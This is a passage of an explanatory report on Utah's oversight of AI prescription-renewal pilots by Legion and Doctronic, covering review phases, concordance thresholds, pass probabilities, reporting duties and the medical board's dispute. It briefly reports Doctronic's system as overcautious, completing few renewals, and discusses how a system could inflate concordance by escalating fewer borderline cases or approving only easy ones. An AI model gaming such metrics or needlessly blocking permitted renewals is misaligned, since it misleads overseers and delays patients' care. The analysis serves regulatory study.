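A second invented patient, Marcus, shows why mania is a trigger for human review. He has taken a steady 10 mg dose of escitalopram for depression for a year and has never been in a psychiatric hospital. When the system asks how he is doing, he says he has never felt better. He sleeps three hours a night without getting tired, he has started two businesses this week, and his friends complain that he talks too fast. He reports no side effects.

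A sudden drop in the need for sleep, fast speech and a burst of new projects are typical signs of mania. If the system checked only for low mood and side effects, it would miss these signs in Marcus and count his treatment as a success. Antidepressants can trigger or worsen mania in people with bipolar disorder, some of whom are diagnosed with ordinary depression because their doctors have only seen them when they were low.

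The system must therefore hold the renewal and escalate the case. A clinician would probably want to speak to Marcus, and perhaps to his psychiatrist, before deciding whether he should keep taking escitalopram. If Marcus sent his request on a Friday evening and Legion counts eight-hour days, his case could reach the queue as late as Wednesday afternoon and still meet the target. Meanwhile, he could keep taking whatever escitalopram he had left.

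## When does a clinician check the AI's decisions?

For Legion's first 250 requests, a clinician checks every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a clinician checks afterwards, and then clinicians check only a random sample each month. Legion can move to the next stage only if the reviewers agree with the AI system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, and then on more than 99% of the next 1,000. This rate of agreement is called concordance.

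Legion had not launched the pilot by 2 December, as Constantin reported, so there is no real concordance rate to judge yet.

### The three phases

| Phase | Requests | When a clinician looks | Concordance needed to move on | Most disagreements allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | More than 98% | 4 |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | After the prescription has gone out | More than 99% | 9 |
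| 3 | All later requests | Monthly, for a random sample | None published | Not published |

The state's public pages don't give the size of the phase 3 sample. Hart put it at around 5 to 10% of requests.

A clinician can do less about a mistake when the check comes later. Suppose the AI system missed the signs of mania in Marcus, the invented patient who was sleeping three hours a night, and approved his escitalopram. In phase 1, a clinician would see the case first and could stop the renewal. In phase 2, Marcus might collect his pills the same afternoon, and a clinician who spotted the mistake later would have to call him or the pharmacy. In phase 3, his case would have at most a 10% chance of being in the sample.

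No public description of Legion's agreement gives a deadline for the phase 2 reviews. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says clinicians must review each Doctronic case soon after the prescription goes out. Legion's terms are probably similar, but a two-day delay would matter much less than a three-week delay.

Phase 3 also includes what TechRepublic called incident-driven audits, in which a particular problem prompts a review. These could catch errors that the random sample misses, but only if somebody notices the problem, and Marcus, who feels wonderful, would have no reason to complain.

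### Physician or clinician?

The state's pages differ on who must review the first 250 requests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a "licensed physician" in its summary of the agreement, but a "licensed clinician" on its page for the pilot. "Clinician" is broader and usually includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also prescribe psychiatric drugs.

The word in the agreement is most likely "clinician". TechRepublic, whose article draws on the full agreement, wrote that a "Utah-licensed clinician" must review these cases. Neither state page specifies a Utah license for the reviewer, so that detail probably came from the agreement.

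Some evidence suggests that physicians review Legion's requests. Hart wrote that "human physicians" would review the first 1,250, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy uses "physician" in its answers about all the refill pilots. But those answers cover three companies, and physicians review requests for Doctronic, so the office may have used the same word for all three.

If so, a Utah nurse practitioner authorized to prescribe could review Legion's cases without breaching the agreement, although the state has told the public to expect a physician. The review would not necessarily be worse, because neither term requires a psychiatrist, and a psychiatric nurse practitioner may well know more about venlafaxine than a physician from another specialty.

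A bigger gap is that no public description of the agreement requires the reviewer to be independent of Legion. If Legion pays the reviewers, they will know that a fifth disagreement in the first 250 requests could hold their employer back. Utah is stricter in its care pathway pilots, where AI systems can diagnose and treat a few conditions, such as mild acne. OAIP says two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage of those pilots.

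### Who decides whether Legion can move on?

OAIP most likely has to approve each of Legion's moves from one phase to the next, though it has not said so. In its answers on the refill pilots, the office says a company enters the second phase only after it meets its benchmarks "and performs well against them", which leaves some room for judgment. It also says Doctronic needs the office's approval to go from phase 1 to phase 2. The same two agencies signed both companies' agreements, and OAIP can end either one at any time, so Legion would be unwise to advance over the office's objection. OAIP does not say who approves the move from phase 2 to phase 3 for either company.

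If Legion misses a threshold, it stays in its current phase. OAIP says of clinical pilots in general that missing a benchmark "does not stretch the timeline. It stops the advance." In phase 1 this protects patients well, because a clinician would keep checking every renewal before it went out. Legion would lose time, since its 12 months would keep running.

A failure in phase 2 is more worrying because the AI system is already sending renewals without a prior check, and stopping the advance to the next phase would not restore that check. No public term automatically returns Legion to phase 1, so OAIP would have to step in. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote that the office can modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks, and OAIP could at least end Legion's agreement.

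It is also unclear whether Legion could try again after a failure, and if so, whether it would start a new batch of 250 requests or add to the old total.

### How good would the system have to be to pass?

Because the first test covers only 250 cases, a system could pass it by luck even if clinicians would disagree with it more than 2% of the time in the long run.

To get more than 98% concordance on 250 requests, Legion needs at least 246 agreements, since 245 is exactly 98%. Four disagreements would therefore pass and five would fail. Now suppose that the system's long-run disagreement rate is 2%. On average, it would have five disagreements in 250 requests, which is one too many, but some batches would go better than others. The chance of exactly *k* disagreements is

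C(250, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* requests out of 250. Adding up the chances of zero, one, two, three and four disagreements gives 0.006 + 0.033 + 0.083 + 0.140 + 0.177 = 0.439. The system would pass about 44% of the time.

The same method works for other disagreement rates and for the second test, which allows at most 9 disagreements in 1,000.

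| Long-run disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The second test is much harder to pass. A system with a 2% disagreement rate would pass about once in 200 tries, and one with a 1% rate would still fail more than half the time. Together, the two tests are a reasonable way to keep a system that often disagrees with clinicians out of phase 3.

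The harder test comes after the AI system starts sending renewals on its own. A 2% disagreement rate would mean about 20 disagreements in those 1,000 requests, and some could concern drugs that patients had already collected.

Retries would make the first test easier to pass. If Legion could start a fresh batch of 250 after each failure, a system with a 2% disagreement rate would pass within two attempts about 68% of the time, and within three about 82% of the time. Adding new requests to the old total would help a weak system less, because its earlier disagreements would still count.

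These figures also depend on each request being independent of the others. But one patient might make several requests within six months and give nearly the same answers each time. The first 250 requests could then come from far fewer than 250 people, and reviewers would learn less from them.

### Could 1,250 reviews rule out a rare but serious error?

Even if clinicians reviewed all 1,250 cases in the first two phases and found no serious errors, they would not know that such errors are very rare. If the true rate of serious errors were *p*, the chance of seeing none in 1,250 independent cases would be (1 − *p*)^1,250. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.24%, the 95% upper bound on the error rate. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one error.

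A rate of 0.24% is roughly 1 serious error in 420 renewals, or about 24 if Legion later expanded to 10,000. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 1,250 cases are too few to tell.

The evidence on wrong approvals would be slightly weaker still, because reviewers can find them only among the requests the system approves. If it escalated 200 of the 1,250 requests, 1,050 approvals would remain, and the upper bound would rise to about 0.28%.

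### What would the monthly samples catch?

Monthly samples should reveal a common problem quickly but could easily miss a rare one. For example, if Legion handled 1,000 renewals a month in phase 3 and 1 in 500 were wrong, about two patients a month would get a renewal they should not have received.

If the system sent 1,000 renewals a month and 0.2% were wrong, a monthly 5% sample of 50 cases would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.998^50) of including a wrong renewal. A 10% sample of 100 cases would have about an 18% chance. Over six months, the chance of sampling at least one wrong renewal would be about 45% with the smaller sample and 70% with the larger one. By then, the system would have sent about 12 wrong renewals.

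The samples would be less useful if the service handled few renewals. At 200 a month, clinicians would look at only 10 to 20 cases, and the sample would have about a 2 to 4% chance of containing an error.

If a sample contains an error, the reviewer still has to recognize it, and OAIP would then have to decide how to respond. The public terms give no concordance threshold for phase 3. A simple percentage threshold would work poorly with such small samples, because a single disagreement in a sample of 50 lowers concordance to 98%, which would have been too low to pass phase 1.

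### What concordance leaves out

Concordance is useful to know because clinicians make these decisions now. But a high rate doesn't prove the decisions are right, because the clinician and the AI system can agree on a wrong decision.

It also doesn't measure how patients do afterwards. Suppose the system renews the sertraline of Dana, the other invented patient, and the reviewer agrees, but her depression returns a month later. Her case still counts as an agreement. If the AI system and the clinician both renew a patient's sertraline out of routine, that counts as an agreement too, even if the patient would have been better off slowly coming off the drug. Legion must report adverse outcomes to the state every month, but it can report only those it learns of.

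A clinician checking the AI's decisions can miss errors that start with what the patient says. Kious, the University of Utah psychiatrist, told Hart that patients may not recognize a side effect, may answer inaccurately, or may say what they think will get them the drug faster. Kious also thought a chatbot could make it easier for patients to change their answers until they got the result they wanted.

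If Marcus reports that he has never felt better but leaves out the sleepless nights and new businesses, a clinician reading his answers may approve the renewal, as the system did. If three patients in 1,000 hide suicidal thoughts and the reviewing clinicians see only their answers, all three cases could count as agreements between the clinicians and the system. Reviewers would catch more of these errors if they called some patients or checked outside records, but the public descriptions include no requirement to do either.

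The AI system may also influence the reviewer. OAIP says that in the first phase of the refill pilots, a physician reviews each refill "the AI recommends", so the reviewer probably knows the system's answer before deciding. People who check a computer's suggestions tend to go along with them, especially when nearly all the earlier ones were right. The review would be a better test if clinicians made their own decision before seeing the system's, but the public terms do not require that either.

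A concordance rate means little unless we know how many of the requests a clinician would have refused. Legion's patients are supposed to be stable, so clinicians will probably approve most of their requests. If clinicians would refuse only 1 request in 100, a program that approved every request without reading it would agree with them 99% of the time. Like any other system with a 1% disagreement rate, it would have an 89% chance of passing the first test. If clinicians would refuse 1 in 20, its chance of passing would be less than 1%.

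### Does a wrong approval count the same as a needless escalation?

Wrong approvals should probably count for more than needless escalations, if needless escalations count as disagreements at all. A wrong approval could leave someone with mania on a drug that makes it worse. A needless escalation takes up a clinician's time and may delay a patient's pills, which can be unpleasant but is usually much less dangerous.

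Under a single concordance rate, a system would advance even if it wrongly approved refills for four suicidal patients in the first 250 requests, as long as it made no other mistakes. A safer system that wrongly approved no one but needlessly sent five healthy, stable patients to a clinician would fail.

That scoring would also be hard to reconcile with OAIP's aim that companies should gain nothing by escalating less, because Legion could improve its concordance by escalating fewer borderline cases. The office could avoid this by counting only the renewals that the system approves. Every disagreement would then be a possible wrong approval, and escalating a case would not lower the score. But Legion could score well by approving only the easiest cases and sending the rest to clinicians, so the escalation rate would have to be published alongside the score.

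The agreement does not appear to require separate counts of wrong approvals and needless escalations. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's list of what Legion must report includes accepted and denied renewals and concordance rates, but neither of these counts. TechRepublic's account of the agreement does not mention them either. The number of denied renewals is not a substitute, because a denial can be right or wrong.

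For Doctronic, reviewers re-examine each disagreement and score its risk, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The scores would at least distinguish a missed suicide risk from a needless delay. Legion's agreement may include the same step, but the state has not said so.

Utah already uses a stricter measure for care pathway pilots. OAIP says that to leave the first stage, such a pilot needs at least 95% concordance, which is looser than Legion's requirement, but also "zero missed hard stops". A hard stop is a condition that must make the system hand the case to a person. Legion's system has similar conditions, including suicidal thoughts and signs of mania. Under the published thresholds, it could miss one of them in four of the first 250 cases and still start sending renewals without a prior check.

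## What must Legion report each month, and what can Utah do in response?

Once its service is running, Legion must send OAIP a monthly report covering renewals accepted and denied, how closely the AI's decisions match clinicians', user complaints and adverse health outcomes. OAIP can respond by asking for more information, changing the terms or ending the agreement. No report from Legion is public. The company probably does not have to file one yet, since Constantin described the Utah pilot on 2 December as still to come.

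The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists those items in its summary of the agreement, and TechRepublic's account of the full text gives the same list. Neither mentions a due date, sample cases, urgent notice of incidents or a final report. The office's contract with Doctronic covers some of these points. Legion's agreement may well have similar clauses, but Utah tailored other parts of the agreement to psychiatry and could have changed these clauses too.

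| Duty | Legion's agreement, as publicly described | Main body of Doctronic's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals accepted and denied | Required | Required |
| Concordance | Required | Required, with separate rates for acceptances and denials |
| Complaints | Required | Required |
| Adverse health outcomes | Required | Required if they result from a renewal and the company becomes aware of them |
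| Due date within the month | Not mentioned | None |
| Redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases | Not mentioned | Required |
| Trends that the company's physicians notice | Not mentioned | Required |
| Urgent notice of an incident | Not mentioned | None |
| Final report | Not mentioned | Within 30 days after the agreement ends |

### What the figures can reveal

The counts of accepted and denied renewals show how many people use the service and how often the system denies requests. If the denial rate falls from 10% one month to 3% the next, patients may be healthier, Legion may have loosened its screening questions, or patients may have learned which answers get them a renewal. OAIP can't determine which explanation is right from the counts alone, but the change gives it a reason to ask Legion about the cause.

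It is unclear how Legion should count escalations. If the system sends a request to a clinician, who then approves it, Legion could record an acceptance, a denial or neither. A separate count of escalations would solve this. The Utah Department of Commerce invited the medical board to look at the "escalation metrics" from Doctronic's pilot, so the state apparently gets such figures from that company.

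Concordance is much more informative when a company splits it as Doctronic must. Imagine two months in which Legion's system accepts 180 requests and denies 20, and clinicians review all of them:

| | Disagreements on acceptances | Disagreements on denials | Overall concordance | Concordance on acceptances | Concordance on denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 4 | 0 | 98% | 97.8% | 100% |
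| Second month | 0 | 4 | 98% | 100% | 80% |

Both months have the same overall rate, but the four wrong approvals in the first are more worrying than the four needless denials in the second. If Legion reports only the overall rate, OAIP cannot tell the two months apart.

The rate could also change because Legion updates its software, and agreement with the earlier version would then be weaker evidence about the current one. The public descriptions of Legion's agreement with Utah do not mention software changes. Doctronic's monthly reports must include "technology assessments", but its contract does not define the term.

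Excerpts from real cases would help OAIP understand the numbers. A clinician reading the answers of Marcus, the invented patient with signs of mania, might notice that the system never asked about sleep. Doctronic's sample must be random and include both successful and unsuccessful cases, which makes it harder for the company to send only favorable ones. OAIP could make that harder still by picking the cases itself.

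Complaints can reveal long waits, billing problems and sometimes harm. Doctronic must tell patients, before they use the service, that they can also complain to the state. Legion's patients can write to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) too, whether or not Legion's agreement requires the same notice. OAIP says first-hand accounts inform its audits. It refers complaints about licensed practitioners to the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL) and complaints about deceptive business practices to the Division of Consumer Protection.

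### Harms that Legion might never hear about

Adverse outcomes matter most but are also the easiest to miss. Suppose Dana, the other invented patient, relapses after a renewal, goes to an emergency department and cancels her Legion subscription. Unless someone tells Legion about the relapse, its report will show an accepted renewal and no harm.

If Dana came back for another renewal, Legion would be more likely to find out, because the system would ask about her symptoms. Legion will therefore tend to learn more about patients who stay than about those who leave, some of whom may have left because they got worse. It could reduce this problem by contacting patients who do not return and reporting how many it failed to reach. The public descriptions of its agreement do not mention a requirement to do either.

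A low count of adverse outcomes can therefore mislead. If Legion had 500 patients and 2% relapsed in a typical month, there would be about 10 relapses a month even if every renewal was correct. A report of only one relapse would more likely mean that Legion had missed the others than that its patients were doing unusually well.

Under Doctronic's contract, the duty to report harm also covers only harm "resulting from" a renewal. The company has to decide whether the renewal caused the harm, which is difficult in psychiatry because depression can return during proper treatment. The wording leaves out harm from a refusal or a delay. If a patient ran out of venlafaxine while waiting for a clinician and developed withdrawal symptoms, the company would have to report the case only if the patient complained.

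The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of Legion's agreement refers to "any user complaints or adverse health outcomes", but the contract itself may be narrower.

### Must Legion report a serious incident immediately?

State law required companies to report harmful incidents immediately when Legion signed its agreement, but no longer does. The old section, reproduced in FindLaw's *Participation in Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory* (2025), told companies to "immediately report" incidents that resulted in consumer harm, a privacy breach or unauthorized use of data. The Utah Legislature repealed it through H.B. 320, effective 6 May. Legion does not appear to have renewed any prescriptions under the pilot by then, so the duty probably ended before Legion had any incidents to report.

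Any duty to give immediate notice must now come from Legion's contract or OAIP's rules. H.B. 320 requires OAIP to make rules on reporting. An older rule, in Justia's *General Participation Requirements* (2024), already let OAIP ask participants for reports on any aspect of their participation. OAIP could use that kind of power to require notice within a day, but the older rule sets no deadline.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) requires Nolla Health and Expect Fitness, which run its care pathway pilots, to report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. A physician must then review every case again. OAIP describes this rule only for those two pilots, and nothing public shows that Legion's agreement contains it.

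Without a similar rule, news of a serious harm could take weeks to reach the state. For example, if Legion learned on 2 February that a patient had been hospitalized and included the case in a report sent on 10 March, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) would find out 36 days after Legion did. The system could keep renewing prescriptions in the meantime. OAIP's general process for health pilots lets companies report adverse events at any time, so Legion could report the case the same day, but the published process sets no deadline for doing so.

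### When would the first report be due?

Legion probably doesn't have to report until it launches. In OAIP's general process, monthly reports start once a company has signed its agreement and deployed its product. Doctronic's reports fit this schedule. It signed in October 2025, and the state had received two monthly reports by the time the service had been live for about three months. The state would have received about five if they had been due from signing.

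Doctronic's contract requires monthly reports without specifying when they start, so it is slightly unclear whether they are due before launch. But the reports must contain information about users, and a company that has not launched has no users. OAIP may have asked Legion for updates on the delay, though neither has published any.

If Legion launches on 31 December and its agreement ends in mid-March 2027, most of its reports will be due within a few months. The dates below also assume that Legion follows OAIP's general process and that its agreement has the same final-report clause as Doctronic's.

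| Approximate date | Document | Results it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| First half of February 2027 | First monthly report | January |
| Mid-February | Annual report and any request for an extension | About six weeks |
| First half of March | Second monthly report | February |
| After the end of March | First quarterly report, if quarters run from launch | January to March |
| Mid-April | Final report, unless OAIP extends the agreement | The whole pilot |

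OAIP might therefore have only one or two monthly reports when it decides whether to extend the agreement. The first quarterly report would come after the agreement had expired, unless OAIP had already extended it.

### How can OAIP check the figures?

Utah's current act requires OAIP to "perform regular audits" of how a company uses its AI technology while an agreement is in effect. H.B. 320 appears to have added this duty, because the old section numbers cited in Doctronic's contract leave no gap where it could have been. The duty applies to Legion either way, since the act covers any agreement in effect. But the act does not define "regular", name an auditor or require OAIP to publish the results.

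The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it verifies companies' key figures, starting with safety, but does not explain how. Some checks would be fairly easy. Every accepted renewal goes to a pharmacy under a prescriber's name, so the office could compare at least a sample of Legion's records with those of pharmacies. To test concordance, it could ask independent clinicians to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer, then compare their decisions with those of Legion's reviewers.

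Adverse outcomes are harder to check because someone has to find out what happened to the patients. OAIP says the monthly reports are not for submitting identifiable patient records. This protects patients' privacy, but it also prevents the office from using a report to identify Dana and ask how she is doing. An auditor would need separate access to Legion's records, and probably to hospital records or the patients themselves.

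*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October on the state's plan to use outside evaluators. For the care pathway pilots, OAIP says independent auditing firms and academic health organizations examine decision logs, with patients' identities removed, and stress-test the safeguards. It does not promise the same for the refill pilots, so OAIP's own staff may be the only people checking Legion's figures.

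### What can Utah do about a bad report?

OAIP can start by raising the problem with Legion. OAIP's general process includes a monthly meeting with each company to review the data and discuss whether the agreement needs to change.

If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, its contract also lets OAIP take the more formal step of demanding fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If OAIP decides that the company cannot offer an adequate plan, the agreement is void and DOPL can enforce its usual rules. The clause sets no deadline for the plan and does not require the company to stop renewing prescriptions while it writes one. If Legion's contract has the same clause, OAIP would need to use another power to protect patients in the meantime.

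OAIP can change Doctronic's terms by requiring further safeguards, and its director can amend the company's proposal in writing after consulting DOPL. The office has already tightened Doctronic's test for leaving phase 1, which now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medications rather than 250 in total. With similar powers over Legion, it could remove a drug from the formulary or again require a clinician to check every renewal.

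The older rule that Justia reproduces also let OAIP "limit participation" for any reason. If that rule is still in force, OAIP could probably use it to cap the number of patients or send Legion back to phase 1. But H.B. 320 changed the law the rule was based on, so OAIP may have replaced it.

Finally, the office can end the agreement at any time. Ending it would stop the AI system from sending new renewals, but it would not cancel prescriptions already at the pharmacy. Some patients would need to find another prescriber quickly, and the public descriptions of the agreement include no plan for helping them.

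OAIP has a lot of discretion over how it responds, since no public term requires it to act after a certain number of complaints or adverse outcomes. A decision about Doctronic's pilot gives some idea of how it might use that discretion. The medical board had urged the state to suspend the pilot, but in April the Utah Department of Commerce refused, arguing that the pilot was safe because a physician was reviewing every refill decision. The state could make the same argument for Legion in phase 1, but not once renewals go out before a clinician has seen them.

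### What can the public see?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy publishes each signed agreement on its page of authorized pilots, so anyone can look up what a company must report. It does not promise to publish the monthly reports. On its home page, it commits more generally to publishing its findings about how people use AI, which lets it choose how much detail to release and when.

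Quarterly reports could tell the public more. Under the general process, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects each company to accompany its quarterly report with a public report or announcement. This should give at least:

- the pilot's current phase
- the dates on which it changed phase, with the results that justified each change
- how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other
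- a general description of the cases on which a reviewer and the AI disagreed

Comparing reviewers with each other would make Legion's concordance rate easier to interpret. If two clinicians working separately disagreed on 4% of requests, but Legion's reviewers disagreed with the AI on only 1%, the reviewers might be deferring to the AI. OAIP says it "expects" public reporting, but it is unclear whether Legion's agreement requires it.

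People can also request unpublished documents under Utah's public records law, the Government Records Access and Management Act. Doctronic's contract states that records held by OAIP may become public, so Legion's monthly reports could also be available on request once they exist. OAIP might redact patient details or business secrets. A request made before launch would probably yield no monthly reports, but it could yield letters or emails about the delay.

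OAIP must also report to the Legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee before 30 November each year. The Utah Legislature requires this public report to cover the AI Learning Laboratory's findings, participants and outcomes, any agreements the office has signed, and recommendations for new laws. An early example, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), lists activities such as surveying licensed professionals, holding a listening tour and hiring staff.

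The deadline for the 2026 report has passed, but no copy appears to be public. The report could include the Legion agreement but not results, because the service had not yet launched. Unless OAIP reports early, the first annual report with Legion's results will come in the fall of 2027, after that year's legislative session and about eight months after the agreement's first term is likely to end.

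## What has Utah's first AI refill pilot shown about this kind of oversight?

Doctronic's pilot has shown that Utah will tighten an agreement after signing it and will keep a pilot running despite its own medical board's objections. The pilot has provided much less evidence on whether AI renewals are safe without a physician's check. In almost nine months, Doctronic's AI system completed fewer than 600 renewals, and physicians probably reviewed most or all of them before they reached a pharmacy.

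Legion had not launched by 2 December, so Doctronic's pilot provides the closest available record of how OAIP and DOPL supervise a company that renews prescriptions with AI.

### How the two agreements compare

| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 23 and 24 October 2025 | Mid-March 2026 |
| Service began | January 2026 | Not by 2 December 2026 |
| Drugs | 192 entries, mostly for primary care | About 15, all psychiatric |
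| Price | $4 per renewal | $19 a month (planned) |
| Reviews before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests |
| Concordance needed to leave phase 1 | No figure in the contract | More than 98% |

The two companies' drug lists overlap more than the table suggests. The formulary in Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy includes 11 of the 13 drugs that press reports name for Legion, all except trazodone and mirtazapine. Those 11 were on the list when Doctronic signed, so Doctronic had permission to renew psychiatric drugs before Legion did.

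Doctronic's system first verifies the patient's identity and prescription, much as Legion's does. It then checks Surescripts, an electronic network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it must escalate the case. Otherwise, it asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent medical events before deciding.

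### What the first reports showed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a short status note about three months into Doctronic's service. The office had received two monthly reports and found them in "substantial compliance" with the contract. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also used a published scale of medical risk to rate the cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

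These results are mildly reassuring, but the ratings came from Doctronic, and the note did not include a concordance rate or the number of renewals. Physicians were also still checking every request, which partly explains the absence of serious incidents.

OAIP and Doctronic had agreed to limit data collection at first to core safety measures and to add economic and public health outcomes, including effects on particular groups of patients, later. The contract allowed this because the company's duties apply "unless the Office determines otherwise in writing", so the published contract does not reliably show what Doctronic sends the state.

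The office had no robust evidence that the service helped anyone. It reported anecdotes about 24-hour availability, support in several languages and convenience for some pharmacists, but it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Under the contract, even the time from request to pharmacy, the service's main selling point, becomes a benchmark only in phase 3. A pilot that stays in phase 1 throughout its first year could therefore come up for extension without much evidence of benefit.

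Outside security testers also found potential weaknesses that deliberate misuse could exploit. OAIP replied that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users and block unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances.

The undated slides that Utah prepared for the medical board are slightly more informative. They list changes that OAIP proposed in May, so they probably date from May or later. According to the slides, clinicians agreed with the AI system as often as they agreed with each other, and the system was generally too cautious. The slides don't give either rate of agreement.

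### The figures through September

The most detailed results became public through journalists. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and KUER, a public radio station, published them on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarizes the findings:

- Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September.
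- The AI completed fewer than 600 of them.
- Doctronic has publicly put its system's agreement with human doctors at 97% and reported no adverse events.
- Ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the company's figures for the state.
- Reviewers had flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and in each case both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

The AI completed at most about a quarter of the requests. This fits the slides' description of an overcautious system, but some patients may also have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug not on the list. If most of the other requests went to physicians, the service saved them less work than Doctronic had hoped.

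The 13 flagged renewals matter more than the 97%. When two physicians reject the same decision, the AI was probably wrong, whereas a single reviewer may just be unusually strict. If all 13 came from the fewer than 600 renewals the AI completed, they make up more than 2% of that total, and the share would be higher if the reviewers had read only some of those cases. Doctronic can still be right that no patient was harmed, because a physician may have stopped some of the renewals, and a patient can take an unsuitable drug without a reported injury.

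An agreement rate of 97% would also be too low for Legion, which needs more than 98% to leave phase 1. Doctronic's contract lists concordance as a benchmark but sets no figure, so the public cannot tell whether 97% meets it.

### Is Doctronic still in phase 1, and did Utah extend the pilot?

Doctronic was still in phase 1 on 6 May, the date of the *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP). No later public source gives the phase, but the September figures suggest little had changed. A medication group now needs 250 filled prescriptions to leave phase 1. The formulary sorts its drugs into nine classes. If OAIP uses those classes as its medication groups and counts the renewals the AI completed toward the requirement, at most two classes could have reached 250.

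The first term of Doctronic's pilot ended around 24 October 2026, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has not announced an extension. Doctronic had to request one about a month earlier, and the contract required the office to decide before the term ended. As of 24 October, the office was still saying publicly that any continuation "is a decision this office has to make".

Utah probably extended the pilot. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic described the service as still available to people in Utah, and without an extension, DOPL's promise not to enforce its rules would have lapsed. This evidence is indirect, though, and the state could easily confirm whether it extended the pilot.

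### The medical board's letter

The most serious test of Utah's oversight came from within the state government. On 20 April, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members (eight physicians and three physician assistants) urged OAIP to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, pending further discussion.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board gave two main reasons. First, its members wrote that each refill calls for a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, possible drug interactions and whether the treatment still works. Without it, patients could stay on outdated or second-best drugs for months or years. Second, the board had learned of the pilot only after it launched, and its members thought people with medical training should review every such proposal beforehand. They also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to patients.

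Steinagel and Boyd, who head DOPL and OAIP, refused the next day. In their reply, published by the Utah Department of Commerce, they argued that a suspension was unnecessary because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision. They also cited the pilot's drug limits, required medical assessment and escalation rules, and wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. They denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome. They reminded the members that the board's role is advisory, and added in a footnote that such letters may be issued only through public meetings.

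The letter became public after the state declined to act, according to an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy says similar disputes could arise in other states with regulatory sandboxes, such as Arizona, Delaware and Texas.

The state had the better argument about immediate danger, because a physician was approving each renewal and patients were not relying on the software alone. A suspension would also have stopped the data collection. But in refusing to suspend the pilot, the state did not answer the board's clinical objection, which applies mainly to the later phases. Steinagel and Boyd wrote that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". OAIP had been more cautious in its own status note, writing that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions about performance.

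The board was largely right about the process. Boyd explained the pilot to members in March, two months after the launch. Doctronic had agreed in its contract to share benchmark results with the medical board, so the parties had expected the board to see the results but not to review the plan.

### What the state asked Doctronic to change

Two weeks after refusing the suspension, OAIP proposed several changes in its May memo. The biggest question was whether the AI system should have to see a patient's medical record. The office considered three options:

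- **Require it.** The AI could renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth visit.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend sharing the record or booking a free visit. Patients could decline both and still get a renewal, but Doctronic would record why.
- **Change nothing.**

The office chose encouragement over a strict rule, which would shut out many people without a regular doctor. One estimate in the memo is that 22% of Utah adults are in that group. OAIP also argued that ordinary care often falls short of the board's ideal. Covering clinicians approve refill requests in batches with limited review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of many drugs without reaching the prescriber.

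That comparison is fair but limited, as the office admitted. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine one. The memo's other main argument, that records would add little because the formulary already left out the drugs for which they matter most, is weaker. In the same memo, OAIP asked for current laboratory results before the system renews certain blood thinners, and for a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. According to Nonalgorithmic, two other drugs on the formulary, the thyroid drug levothyroxine and a heart failure drug, also need blood tests for safe use.

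OAIP also wanted Doctronic to:

- drop flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms
- ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding and planned procedures before every renewal
- stop the AI from renewing short courses of steroids
- delete a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice

Some of this clearly happened. OAIP now lists flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills, as removed from the formulary. The slides also mention, without details, better access to records, clearer terms on liability and a "clarification of process" for certain drugs.

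The liability terms may have taken longer to change. Nonalgorithmic cites a JAMA Internal Medicine article that reported Doctronic's terms still denied a physician–patient relationship and capped damages. The article was published on 31 August, almost four months after the memo, but medical journals can take months to publish, so the terms may have changed by then. OAIP now says its agreements prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

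### Was the count of 250 always per medication group?

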